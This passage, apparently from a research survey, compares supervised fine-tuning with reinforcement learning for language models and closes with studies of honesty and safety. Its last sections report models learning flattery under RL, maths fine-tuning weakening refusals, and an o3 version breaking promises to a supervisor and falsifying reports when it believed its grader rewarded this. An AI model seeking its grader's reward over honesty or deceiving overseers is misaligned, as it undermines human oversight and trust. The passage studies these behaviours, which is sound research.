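| MATH | 43.8 | 64.9 | 60.7 | 64.4 |
| AMC 2023 | 18.8 | 38.1 | 31.3 | 36.4 |
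| Minerva | 13.0 | 20.9 | 24.0 | 23.8 |

The DFT scores nearly agree, while the SFT scores differ by 11 to 17 points. The untrained model also scored higher in Gan and colleagues' tests (46.5% on MATH, compared with 31.7% in Wu and colleagues' tests), so the two groups must have tested differently. Wu and colleagues used a 500-problem subset of MATH. They also sampled at a temperature of 1, which may explain part of the difference. That temperature lowers the score of a model that spreads its probability widely, and DFT concentrates a model's probability on fewer options. Some of DFT's advantage over SFT might disappear with a lower sampling temperature.

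Better demonstrations also narrowed the gap between SFT and DFT. Trained on about 45,000 problems with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 29.2% after SFT and 38.2% after DFT, although these runs also lasted three epochs instead of one.

### When ignoring unlikely tokens does harm

Reducing the weight of unlikely tokens should hurt when the model needs to learn those tokens. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1% to a poet's correct birthplace. SFT changes the logit of that token by 0.99, while DFT changes it by 0.0099. DFT in effect relies on the model's existing preferences being mostly right, which is reasonable for mathematics if the model was pretrained on a lot of it, but not for a fact that was not in its training data.

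Wu and colleagues checked this on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people typed into a search engine. Accuracy rose from 31.2% to 36.6% with SFT and fell to 30.1% with DFT.

*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a wider study, supports the same explanation. It compared several losses of this kind on eight models and 27 benchmarks. Losses that reduce the weight of unlikely tokens did better where the starting model was strong, the ordinary SFT loss did better where the model was weak, and neither was consistently better in between.

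Gan and colleagues compromise by keeping a token's full weight unless its probability falls below a threshold. This preserves more signal from moderately unlikely tokens, but the tokens of a completely unfamiliar fact would still fall below the threshold. Their method also compares each demonstration with a teacher's solutions and the model's own attempts, using advantages like those in GRPO. Averaged over six mathematics tests, it scored about 55% with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with 50% for DFT, 49% for GRPO and 47% for SFT.

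### Drift, and an anchor against it

DFT can also create a feedback loop, because it gives a demonstration more weight as the demonstration becomes more likely, which makes it more likely still. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, argue that training therefore concentrates on fewer and fewer examples. When they trained LLaMA-2-7B on medical questions, DFT increased the model's KL divergence from its starting point much more than their own method did.

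Their remedy is to add a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$L_{\text{ASFT}}(\theta)=L_{\text{DFT}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\text{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s))\big]$$

where $s$ is the text so far, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\lambda$ is 0.05. This is forward KL, and reverse KL worked less well in their tests. The table shows average accuracy in percent, with LLaMA-2-7B for medicine and programming and Qwen2.5-7B for mathematics.

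| Training data | Before training | SFT | DFT | Anchored SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 10,000 examples | 31.4 | 33.4 | 29.2 | 42.0 |
| Medicine, 100,000 examples | 31.4 | 35.7 | 38.1 | 40.0 |
| Mathematics, 10,000 examples | 12.6 | 16.7 | 27.8 | 28.8 |
| Mathematics, 100,000 examples | 12.6 | 19.2 | 26.0 | 30.5 |
| Programming, 10,000 examples | 20.3 | 26.4 | 19.8 | 27.0 |

(Another table in the paper puts DFT at 26.0% with 10,000 medical examples.)

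The anchor helps most where DFT failed. Adding the same penalty to ordinary SFT lowered its medical score to 31.0%, so the improvement comes from combining the penalty with DFT. Anchored SFT also nearly matched DAPO, a variant of GRPO that scored 42.3% in medicine. On a comparable measure of training time, DAPO took 21.6 hours and anchored SFT took 0.65 hours. The main drawback of anchored SFT is memory use, which more than doubled because training needs a second copy of the model. A version that trains only a small set of added parameters avoided most of that increase and scored 39.5%.

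The medical results don't clearly show that the model learned facts. Before training, LLaMA-2-7B scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so part of the gain may come from learning how to answer such questions. That could also explain why ten times as much data made anchored SFT slightly worse. Anchored SFT also doesn't reliably improve on DFT. In Gan and colleagues' mathematics tests, it beat DFT on average with Qwen2.5-Math-7B but did worse with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and DeepSeekMath-7B.

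### SFT as a lower bound on expected reward

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, link the objectives themselves. Suppose a person or model, $\mu$, writes answers to a prompt and a filter keeps the correct ones. If $\mu$ can produce every answer that the trained model might give, importance sampling turns the model's expected reward into an average over answers from $\mu$:

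$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\,r(y)\right]$$

For any positive number $u$, $u\ge 1+\log u$, with equality only at $u=1$. Applying this to the ratio gives

$$J(\theta)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[r(y)\Big(1+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\Big)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[r(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\text{constant}$$

The reward is 1 for answers the filter keeps and 0 for the rest, so the remaining average is the share of answers kept times their average log-probability under the model. That average log-probability is the SFT loss with its sign reversed, so reducing the loss on filtered data raises a lower bound on the expected reward. Robotics researchers had already used this objective in the 2000s under the name reward-weighted regression.

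The guarantee weakens as the model moves away from $\mu$, because the ratio moves away from 1. Qin and Springenberg illustrate this with a choice between two levers. The right lever always gives a reward of 1, and the left lever does so half the time. A data source that pulls each lever equally often gets twice as many successes from the right one, so SFT on the successes trains the model to pull the right lever two-thirds of the time. The formula gives the following values.

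| Chance of pulling the right lever | Expected reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | Minus infinity |

SFT stops at two-thirds because the bound peaks there, although the expected reward keeps rising past that point. The filtered data contains the left lever's lucky successes but not its failures. If each lever always paid or never paid, the filter would remove every bad choice and SFT would learn the best policy. The closest thing in language models is a solution that reaches the right answer by luck despite poor reasoning.

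Repeating the process also solves the problem. If each new model generates the next batch, the odds of choosing the right lever double each round, and after five rounds the model pulls it 97% of the time. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) makes the general point that training without negative examples keeps a model near its data source, which limits how far it can improve before it needs new samples.

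Qin and Springenberg's own solution is to weight each demonstration by how much more likely it is under a recent copy of the model than under $\mu$. As this copy approaches the current model, the bound approaches the true expected reward. In the lever example, the model then learns to pull only the right lever. They limited the weights to keep them from growing too large and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 1,000 examples used to train s1.1. It scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 56.7% after ordinary SFT, a difference of three problems. They couldn't obtain the teacher's probabilities, so they used the starting model's instead, which weakens the link between the theory and the result.

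A tighter bound doesn't guarantee a better model. Zhu and colleagues prove that the whole-answer form of DFT has a tighter bound than SFT whenever the demonstrations differ in probability, but Wu and colleagues' model learned nothing when trained with that form.

### The reward implied by a fine-tuned model

SFT also has a connection with DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Rearranging the formula for $\pi^*$, the target of RL with a drift penalty of strength $\beta$, gives the reward that a policy implies:

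$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to the prompt. We can use this formula to find a reward for which a given fine-tuned model is the best policy. Suppose SFT raises the correct answer in the earlier example from 0.3 to 0.6 and lowers the likelier wrong one from 0.6 to 0.3. With $\beta=0.05$, the implicit reward of the correct answer is then about 0.07 higher than that of the wrong one. DPO widens such gaps directly.

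*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) derives SFT from a search for such a reward. It starts with the problem of matching the demonstrator's behavior while staying close to the starting model. Measuring the match by total variation distance and treating certain value terms as constants reduces this problem to the SFT loss. Other measures give different losses.

This result puts SFT and DPO in one framework, but it gives little evidence that the implicit reward is a good one. A model fine-tuned on nonsense also has an implicit reward, and that reward is high for nonsense.

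In the derivation, the term that contains the starting model is a constant, so it vanishes from the gradient and nothing in SFT pulls the model back toward its starting point. Wang and colleagues suggest using a lower learning rate to limit the drift. In tests of instruction following, a lower rate raised a model's win rate after SFT and DPO from 15.6% to as much as 21.5%. But Limozin and colleagues found that a learning rate ten times lower than usual had weakened SFT in mathematics.

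### Adding a baseline to SFT

*Distill Where You Fail* (2026) describes SFT as an off-policy policy gradient in which every demonstration has an advantage of 1. In RL, a correct answer to a problem that the model already solves 90% of the time would have an advantage of only 0.1.

In *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) restore this adjustment by weighting each demonstration by 1 minus the model's current success rate on the same problem. They estimate that rate from two rollouts, so the weight is 1 if both fail, 0.5 if one succeeds and 0 if both succeed. The model never trains on the rollouts.

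This weighting is almost the reverse of DFT's, which gives the least weight to text with low probability under the model. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their weight doesn't follow algebraically from the policy gradient. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, and in the three-answer example the SFT step of +0.7 already contains the factor $1-0.3$. The weight makes more sense for long solutions, because a model may nearly always solve a problem in its own way and still give the demonstrator's wording almost no probability. SFT would then push it to change a method that works.

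The test used 10,000 multiple-choice mathematics problems with solutions from a much larger Qwen3 model. SFT lowered Qwen3-1.7B-Base's score on MATH-500 from 56.4% to 52.2% and its GPQA-Diamond score from 25.8% to 17.2%. When SFT used the weights, the model scored 57.4% and 26.3%, so the weights prevented the drops but barely improved on the original model. GRPO with eight rollouts per problem reached 59.4% and 28.8%. On the smaller Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the weights made no difference on MATH-500, where both kinds of SFT scored 24.2% and GRPO scored 36.2%.

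## If both methods fit the same data, why does a detour through a reward help?

Learning a reward first probably helps because learning to judge answers often takes less data than learning to write them. Once a model can judge answers well, RL can use computation to train a model to write them well. The evidence comes mainly from small models that summarize Reddit posts, and later studies support some parts of this explanation and contradict others.

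### Where could extra information come from?

Developers can train a reward model on human preferences and then run RL on its scores, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, or they can fit the policy directly to the preferences with DPO. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why the first method usually produces better models when it seems to use no extra information.

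The puzzle rests on the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory. If a reward model $\hat r$ learns about people's preferences $P$ only through a dataset $D$, then

$$I(P;\hat r)\le I(P;D)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. The reward model can lose information that the dataset contains, but it can't add any. Sampling new answers from the policy doesn't add any either, because no person judges them. Their scores come from the reward model, and so from the old data.

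The detour through a reward is puzzling only when developers learn the reward from data that they could have fitted directly. With a verifiable reward, running tests on a new rollout can provide information that no demonstration or preference label contained. A stronger teacher's grades in on-policy distillation also add new information.

### When both routes lead to the same model

Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions the detour makes no difference. A policy can itself act as a reward model if we score each answer by its log-probability, $\log\pi(y\mid x)$. Suppose the separate reward model can express exactly the same set of scores as the policies can, and that every stage of training finds the exact optimum. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that fits the preferences best. Then

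$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]+\mathbb{H}(\pi)$$

where $\mathbb{H}(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, a bonus for varied answers. The right-hand side is RL on the learned reward. Both routes choose from the same scores to fit the same preferences, so the best reward model is $\hat r=\log\hat\pi$. Substituting this into the RL objective gives $-\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$, which is highest when $\pi=\hat\pi$.

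A second theorem replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty for drifting from the starting model and shows that RL then gives the same policy as DPO. It also assumes that the policy class contains the best possible policy for each way of fitting the preferences.

The third result is about demonstrations. SPIN, a method from 2024, treats each demonstration as a preferred answer and a sample from the model as a rejected one. In a version with a linear loss, the rejected samples have no effect on average:

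$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The expected gradient is therefore the same as in SFT for any model. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C at probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the model samples C most often, so training penalizes C most often. But each penalty on A or B raises C's probability, and on average these effects cancel exactly. Negative examples help only if something distinguishes the bad samples from the good ones. The original SPIN uses a logistic loss that weights pairs differently, so the cancellation isn't exact there.

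### The gap in a controlled experiment

The theorems predict a tie, so Swamy and colleagues tested whether the methods tie in practice. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using about 93,000 human comparisons. For the direct method, they ran DPO on these comparisons. For the detour, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT model and adding only one linear layer. The policy then generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries.

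Using DPO for both routes removed any difference between optimizers, but it also means the experiment doesn't use a policy gradient. The experiment compares online training, which uses sampled answers that a learned reward has scored, with offline training, which fits the fixed dataset.

Online training beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 percentage points when GPT-4o compared summaries, and the gap stayed about the same when both methods had less data. The researchers had tuned offline DPO until it did better than in earlier studies, so a weak baseline doesn't seem to explain the gap. Online training also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without any new human judgments.

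### Other explanations

Perhaps feedback on a model's own answers is more useful. Swamy and colleagues object that these answers add no information, and that someone with enough computing power could find the best policy for a reward without sampling. But real training runs have limited computing power, so this objection doesn't rule out a practical benefit.

Online training might also help by keeping the policy closer to its starting model, but earlier studies that added an explicit KL penalty to DPO didn't close the whole gap, and some offline methods work well without one. Swamy and colleagues add that both of their methods used the same penalty. This is weaker evidence against the explanation, because critics of DPO argue that its penalty fails specifically on answers the dataset doesn't cover.

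Another possibility is that redundant samples still make the optimum easier to find, as extra filled squares make a sudoku easier to solve. The researchers tested this by nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training, but the results barely improved.

Another possible explanation is that reward models benefit more than policies from varied data. To test this, the researchers built a narrower dataset, in which the SFT model wrote all the summaries and GPT-4o chose the winners. Online training still improved a model that had finished DPO, but when it started from the SFT model, it now did only about as well as offline DPO. This suggests that part of the original gap came from where the summaries came from, which supports the idea that a model's own answers are more useful.

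Finally, reward models might generalize better than policies to unfamiliar answers. When reward models and policies were each used to pick the best summary from a set of samples, the reward models picked better ones. But they were also more accurate on held-out comparisons of the same kind as the training data, so better generalization to unfamiliar answers can't be the whole explanation.

### Simple judges and complicated writers

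Swamy and colleagues favor an explanation based on the generation-verification gap, the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognizing one. A reward model may need to learn something simpler than a policy does. It scores a finished summary, whereas a policy must give the first word a probability that accounts for every way the summary might continue.

They give the example of a maze. A judge only has to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy needs the right direction at every junction. Suppose there are 100 junctions with four directions at each. That gives $4^{100}$ possible policies, and choosing one takes 200 bits of information. If there are only 1,000 plausible rules for judging a route, choosing a rule takes about 10 bits. RL can work out the best policy for each rule, so learning a reward first leaves at most 1,000 policies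 to consider.

A detour through a reward can help without violating the data processing inequality. It creates no information about preferences, but it adds the assumption that a simple rule explains them. If that assumption is right, less data is enough.

Another theorem expresses this idea formally. If the reward model comes from a set of simple rewards $\mathcal{R}_{\text{simple}}$, RL finds

$$\hat\pi_{\text{RL}}=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{simple}})}\;\sum_i\log\sigma\big(\log\pi(y_w^i\mid x^i)-\log\pi(y_l^i\mid x^i)\big)$$

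where $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{simple}})$ contains only the policies that are best under some simple reward, and $y_w^i$ and $y_l^i$ are the preferred and rejected answers in comparison $i$. This is direct fitting over a smaller set of policies. The theorem assumes that the RL step is exact and that the resulting policy's own scores also count as simple. It doesn't show that neural networks prefer simple rewards, for which Swamy and colleagues rely on other research.

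### Making the gap disappear

Judging summaries seems fairly simple. Reward models much smaller than the policy selected from its samples nearly as well as reward models of the policy's size, and larger ones did no better.

If this is why online training helps, it should not help on tasks where judging an answer is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. The first was to summarize each post in two words, which takes almost no planning. Online training after offline DPO added at most about one percentage point.

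In the second task, the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a particular reference summary. A perfect judge would need to know the reference, and a model that knew it could copy it. Online training didn't improve the score. The model hadn't reached its limit, because more offline DPO helped slightly.

Both results fit the prediction, but they have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries leave less room for any method to improve. For ROUGE-L, the reward model may have been inaccurate, since it had to predict how closely a summary matched a text it wasn't given. If the explanation is right, the gap should also close with enough data, but it stayed steady at every dataset size the researchers tried.

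### Replies from 2025 and 2026

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute part of this account. They agree that policies are often worse judges than separate reward models, but disagree that the reason is that a policy must also learn to write good answers.

A DPO-trained policy used as a judge scores each answer by its implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$. Razin and colleagues prove that such a policy can score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin $\delta$ while its chance of writing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If $\delta/\beta$ is 2, the factor is about 7.4. A model that wrote a correct answer once in a billion tries before training could then rank every correct answer above every wrong one and still write a correct answer at most about 7.4 times in a billion.

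One experiment tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These are easy to check but hard to find. After training, Pythia-1B couldn't write any valid routes, but it distinguished valid from invalid ones 99.3% of the time using its own probabilities and 98.0% of the time as a separate reward model.

Razin and colleagues instead blame the policy's reliance on particular words. In a simple experiment, they trained models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over ones that disagreed. Separate reward models and policies both judged perfectly on the original wording. On paraphrases, the reward models stayed perfect, while the policies chose correctly only about 2% of the time. In a broader test, they trained six models on UltraFeedback, a collection of chat preferences. The table shows how often, in percent, the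 reward models and policies chose the preferred answer.

| Test answers | Separate reward model | Policy as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |

This weakens Swamy and colleagues' argument that the policies' lower accuracy as judges supports the simple-judge explanation. But Razin and colleagues accept that a generation-verification gap could still explain why policies trained with RL write better than those trained with DPO.

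*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) supports the idea that learning a simple reward takes less data. It analyzes a task with two-token answers, in which the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons as training data, the error in the learned reward is roughly proportional to $k\log d/n$ for a separate reward model and to $d/n$ for DPO. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, the reward model needs about a fourteenth as much data as DPO, ignoring constants. However, the reward model only achieves this rate when it is fitted with a method that looks specifically for rewards with few relevant features.

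An extension of the equivalence theorems covers models that can't represent the ideal solution. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy model can't represent the best policy, the detour through a reward model does at least as well as DPO. If the reverse is true, DPO does at least as well. Small experiments with GPT-2 followed both patterns. A detour through a poor reward model can therefore give worse results than DPO.

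### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Swamy and colleagues used preference data in their main experiments, and this data already includes rejected answers. They argue that the same reasoning applies to SFT, but they support this by citing other people's work on inverse RL, which infers a reward from demonstrations and then trains a policy on it.

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, derive the method from the same goal as SFT, making the demonstrations likely. They look for a reward $r_\phi$ whose best policy, under a drift penalty of strength $\beta$, gives the demonstrations the highest probability. The gradient is

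$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big]\Big)$$

where $\pi$ is the best policy for the current reward. Each update raises the reward of demonstrations and lowers that of the policy's own answers. RL then improves the policy, and the two steps alternate.

Suppose the reward can only be a constant times the answer's length, and that demonstrations average 200 words while the model's answers average 300. The reward will favor shorter answers until the averages match, and nothing else about the demonstrations will matter. If the reward can distinguish every possible answer, the policy has to match the demonstrations' whole distribution, just as in SFT. Inverse RL therefore learns something different from SFT only if something limits the reward or makes simple rewards easier to find.

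In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) tested a deliberately simple reward. It used eight features of an answer: its length, its mix of topics, and its helpfulness and harmlessness as scored by another model, Gemma 3 27B. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GPT-5.1's demonstrations of how to answer adults and children. The table shows the percentage of comparisons, excluding ties, in which an AI judge preferred each trained model's answers to the original model's.

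| Training | 500 demonstrations | 4,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.9 | 79.0 |
| RL on the learned reward | 64.6 | 72.1 |
| SFT, then RL on the learned reward | 65.5 | 85.8 |
| RL on Gemma's scores only | – | 72.4 |
| SFT, then RL on Gemma's scores only | – | 73.8 |

The learned reward beat SFT when demonstrations were scarce and lost to it when they were plentiful, as the simple-judge explanation predicts. With 500 demonstrations, though, the margins of error overlap slightly. Gemma also supplied judgments that the demonstrations didn't contain, so the two methods didn't have the same information. The learned reward did no better than Gemma's scores alone without SFT, but much better after SFT, so the demonstrations contained something useful that SFT hadn't taught the model.

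Inverse RL can also help when demonstrations leave out the reasoning. To maximize the probability of a bare answer, SFT would have to add up the probabilities of every chain of thought that could lead to it, which is impractical. Cai and colleagues instead let the model reason freely and trained a critic to distinguish its answers from the expert's. On Countdown, their method beat the best alternative that didn't use an answer checker by 13.7 percentage points and nearly matched RL that did use one. It also gained 8.2 points on a set of mathematics problems where checking an answer can be as hard as solving the problem. The critic saw the expert's answer next to the model's, which made judging easier, so this gain doesn't necessarily contradict the simple-judge explanation.

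The results are less consistent when the reward covers the reasoning itself. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) compared SFT with three versions of a learned reward. The best version beat SFT in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, although choosing it after seeing the scores favors the learned reward. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.1% after SFT, 85.8% with a reward based on the end of each solution and 38.4% with one based on every token. The method also counted the model's own solutions as good examples if their final answers matched the expert's. Because the demonstrations were used to check answers in this way, the reward was close to a verifiable one.

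A reward can also combine a checker with demonstrations. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) does this because verifiable rewards leave much of an answer's quality unconstrained. For example, a program can pass all its tests and still be nearly unreadable. The method keeps the checker and adds a second reward from a model trained to distinguish human demonstrations from the policy's answers.

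## What does each method do to a model's honesty, safety and motives?

SFT teaches a model the behavior in its demonstrations, including faults nobody noticed. RL teaches it whatever behavior earns a high score, even if that means misleading the scorer. Either method can make a model safer or more dangerous. Most safe behavior in Google's Gemini models seems to come from pretraining and SFT. The best evidence that models learn to please their graders comes from RL. But few experiments compare how the two methods affect behavior when the model is the same and the data are equivalent.

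### How a trait can spread without a direct reward

If 20% of the demonstrations in an SFT dataset flatter the user, a model that imitates them perfectly will also flatter in 20% of its answers, and more training on the same data won't raise that share. The model may also copy the outward form of good conduct, such as opening with a warning, without learning when to refuse. If the demonstrator knows more than the model, imitation can teach the model to bluff by asserting things it doesn't know.

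RL can make flattery more common even if nobody intended to reward it. Consider a simple kind of selection that multiplies each answer's probability by its reward and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Let $z$ be 1 for answers that flatter and 0 for the rest. One round of selection changes the share of flattering answers by

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[z]=\frac{\text{Cov}(r,z)}{\mathbb{E}[r]}$$

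where $r$ is the reward and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if flattering answers tend to score higher. This is a simple case of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If graders approve 60% of flattering answers and 50% of the others, the share rises from 20% to 23% in one round and to 61% in ten. If graders dislike flattery, the same process removes it, which imitation wouldn't do.

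*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this idea in a simulation with GRPO. The reward depended only on an action's quality, not on a separate trait that the researchers had linked to quality. The trait became more common when it accompanied high quality and less common when it accompanied low quality. If no action displayed the trait, training couldn't change its frequency. RL can therefore spread only traits that the model already has from pretraining or SFT.

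### Which stage makes a model safe?

In 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues compared models after SFT with models after RL from human feedback. The RL-trained models did better on unfamiliar prompts but gave less varied answers. The study measured the quality of summaries and replies, so it provides little evidence about safety. The RL stage also used human judgments that the SFT stage didn't have.

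Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal report by the company's interpretability team, tests this more directly. The team ran SFT with Gemini's usual data on versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, then compared the resulting models with the released ones. Most of the safety-related properties seemed to come from pretraining and SFT rather than later stages such as RL. The team hadn't expected this, and cautions that it may not hold for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini.

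This comparison keeps the pretrained model fixed, but the result depends on what Gemini's RL rewards. If it mostly rewards solving tasks, a small effect on safety wouldn't show what RL could do when developers aim it at safety.

*Beyond SFT* (2025) favors RL for making reasoning models safer. SFT on safety demonstrations sometimes lowered scores in mathematics and science, depending on which of three published datasets the researchers used. RL improved safety more consistently across different kinds of risk, and this held for IBM's Granite models. Since SFT's results varied so much with the dataset, some of RL's advantage may come from flaws in the demonstrations.

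### Harmless mathematics and weaker refusals

SFT can make a model less safe even when its data contains nothing harmful. Ren and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained models on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests. GPT-4.1 scored the answers for harmfulness, and an attack counted as successful if the answer got the highest score. The researchers also searched the answers for phrases that excused complying with the request, such as "for educational purposes". The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B-Base.

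| Training | Successful attacks | Answers with excuses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 6.3% |
| Mathematics solutions without long reasoning | 23.3% | 31.0% |
| The same solutions with long reasoning | 53.7% | 67.3% |

Both datasets had the same questions and final solutions, so the mathematics can't explain the difference. Attacks also succeeded more often on two other models after training with long reasoning. Before training, the models often refused harmful requests in a sentence or two. Afterwards, they tended to begin with a warning, justify helping, and then give harmful details with caveats.

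Ren and colleagues suggest that models learn persistence from the long solutions. A model that has learned to look for a way around every obstacle in a mathematics problem may treat its own refusal as another obstacle. Across versions saved during the long-reasoning run, excuses and successful attacks rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because a longer answer also has more room for both excuses and harmful details.

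The experiment holds the model, questions and solutions fixed, but it compares only two kinds of SFT. Ren and colleagues don't report HEx-PHI scores for their GRPO runs, so the study doesn't show whether RL on the same problems would have weakened refusals less. The models also hadn't been instruction-tuned, so a finished assistant might react differently.

Scores on two tests related to honesty rose after training, even though safety declined. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, judges rated 84.7% of Qwen3-8B-Base's answers truthful before training and 93.6% after SFT with long reasoning. On HaluEval, which tests whether models can spot invented facts, Qwen3-14B-Base scored 54.7% before training and 72.8% after SFT. Two versions trained with GRPO on the same questions scored 67.5% and 70.9%. Answer format affects these scores, so small differences between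 the methods mean little.

### Teaching a model to reason about rules

Demonstrations can also show a model how to reason about safety. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a combination of SFT and RL that the company used for its o-series reasoning models.

OpenAI starts with a model trained to be helpful without any safety data. It puts the relevant safety rules in the prompt and has a reasoning model write answers whose chains of thought refer to those rules. A reward model that is also given the rules filters these answers. OpenAI then deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the filtered examples, so the model has to recall the rules by itself. Finally, RL with the same reward model trains it to use its chain of thought more effectively.

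In one example, a user asked in a simple cipher how to take payments that the police couldn't trace. OpenAI's o1 decoded the message, detected the attempt to get around its rules, identified the relevant rule and refused. In tests, o1 resisted such tricks better than GPT-4o and models from other companies, while refusing few harmless requests.

Those models differ in far more than their safety training, so comparing them can't show what each stage contributed. In the full paper, OpenAI also tested models that got safety data in only one of the two stages. Their results fell between those of the full method and a model with no safety data, which suggests that both stages helped. But the reward model had also selected the SFT demonstrations, so even the SFT-only model benefited from it.

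*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) rebuilt the method with open models, using SFT on a stronger model's reasoning followed by GRPO. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, which made their demonstrations safer. The paper also traces some of the student's remaining unsafe behavior to its base model, which suggests that training on safe reasoning doesn't fully replace what the base model learned earlier.

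A written rule can't cover every situation, and a model that applies one too literally may refuse harmless requests. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, therefore train models to reason about past cases as well as rules. A case shows how a rule applies, which may help with new situations, but it doesn't necessarily explain why the rule exists. To find out whether explaining a rule's purpose helps, researchers would need to train the same model on the same rules and examples, with and without that explanation.

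RL can also reward good character directly. OpenAI researchers reported in 2026 that RL on realistic scenarios, with rewards for traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction, improved behavior on several other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with open data on GPT-OSS-20B. After only 100 steps of GRPO, the model behaved better in areas outside its training data and was harder to corrupt by prompting it to play a harmful character. The effect was much weaker on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien think those models either needed better training data or had less room to improve.

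### Does RL teach a model to please its grader?

A model can behave well because it has learned to do what its developers want, or because it has learned to do what its grader rewards. Its answers look the same either way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell these two motives apart. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that the model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

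The method changes the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one version, the documents state that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other version reverses these preferences. The documents describe only each party's preferences and never show an AI acting on them, so the model can't just copy the behavior. The two parties have opposing preferences because a well-meaning model trained only on the grader's might assume that everyone else shared them.

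The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in an RL run that contained no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a programming task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
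|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Such heavy dependence on this belief is dangerous because the model's honesty could disappear if it decided that nobody was grading it. In one transcript that the researchers selected, the late version called its plan "explicit deception" in its reasoning before it broke the promise. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

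Højmark and colleagues also used preferences with no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 programming tests, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users, OpenAI's leadership or European law as RL continued. Its choices between those other parties changed much less, so the later versions weren't just more responsive to the documents overall. The trend was clear on some tests and weak or uncertain on others.

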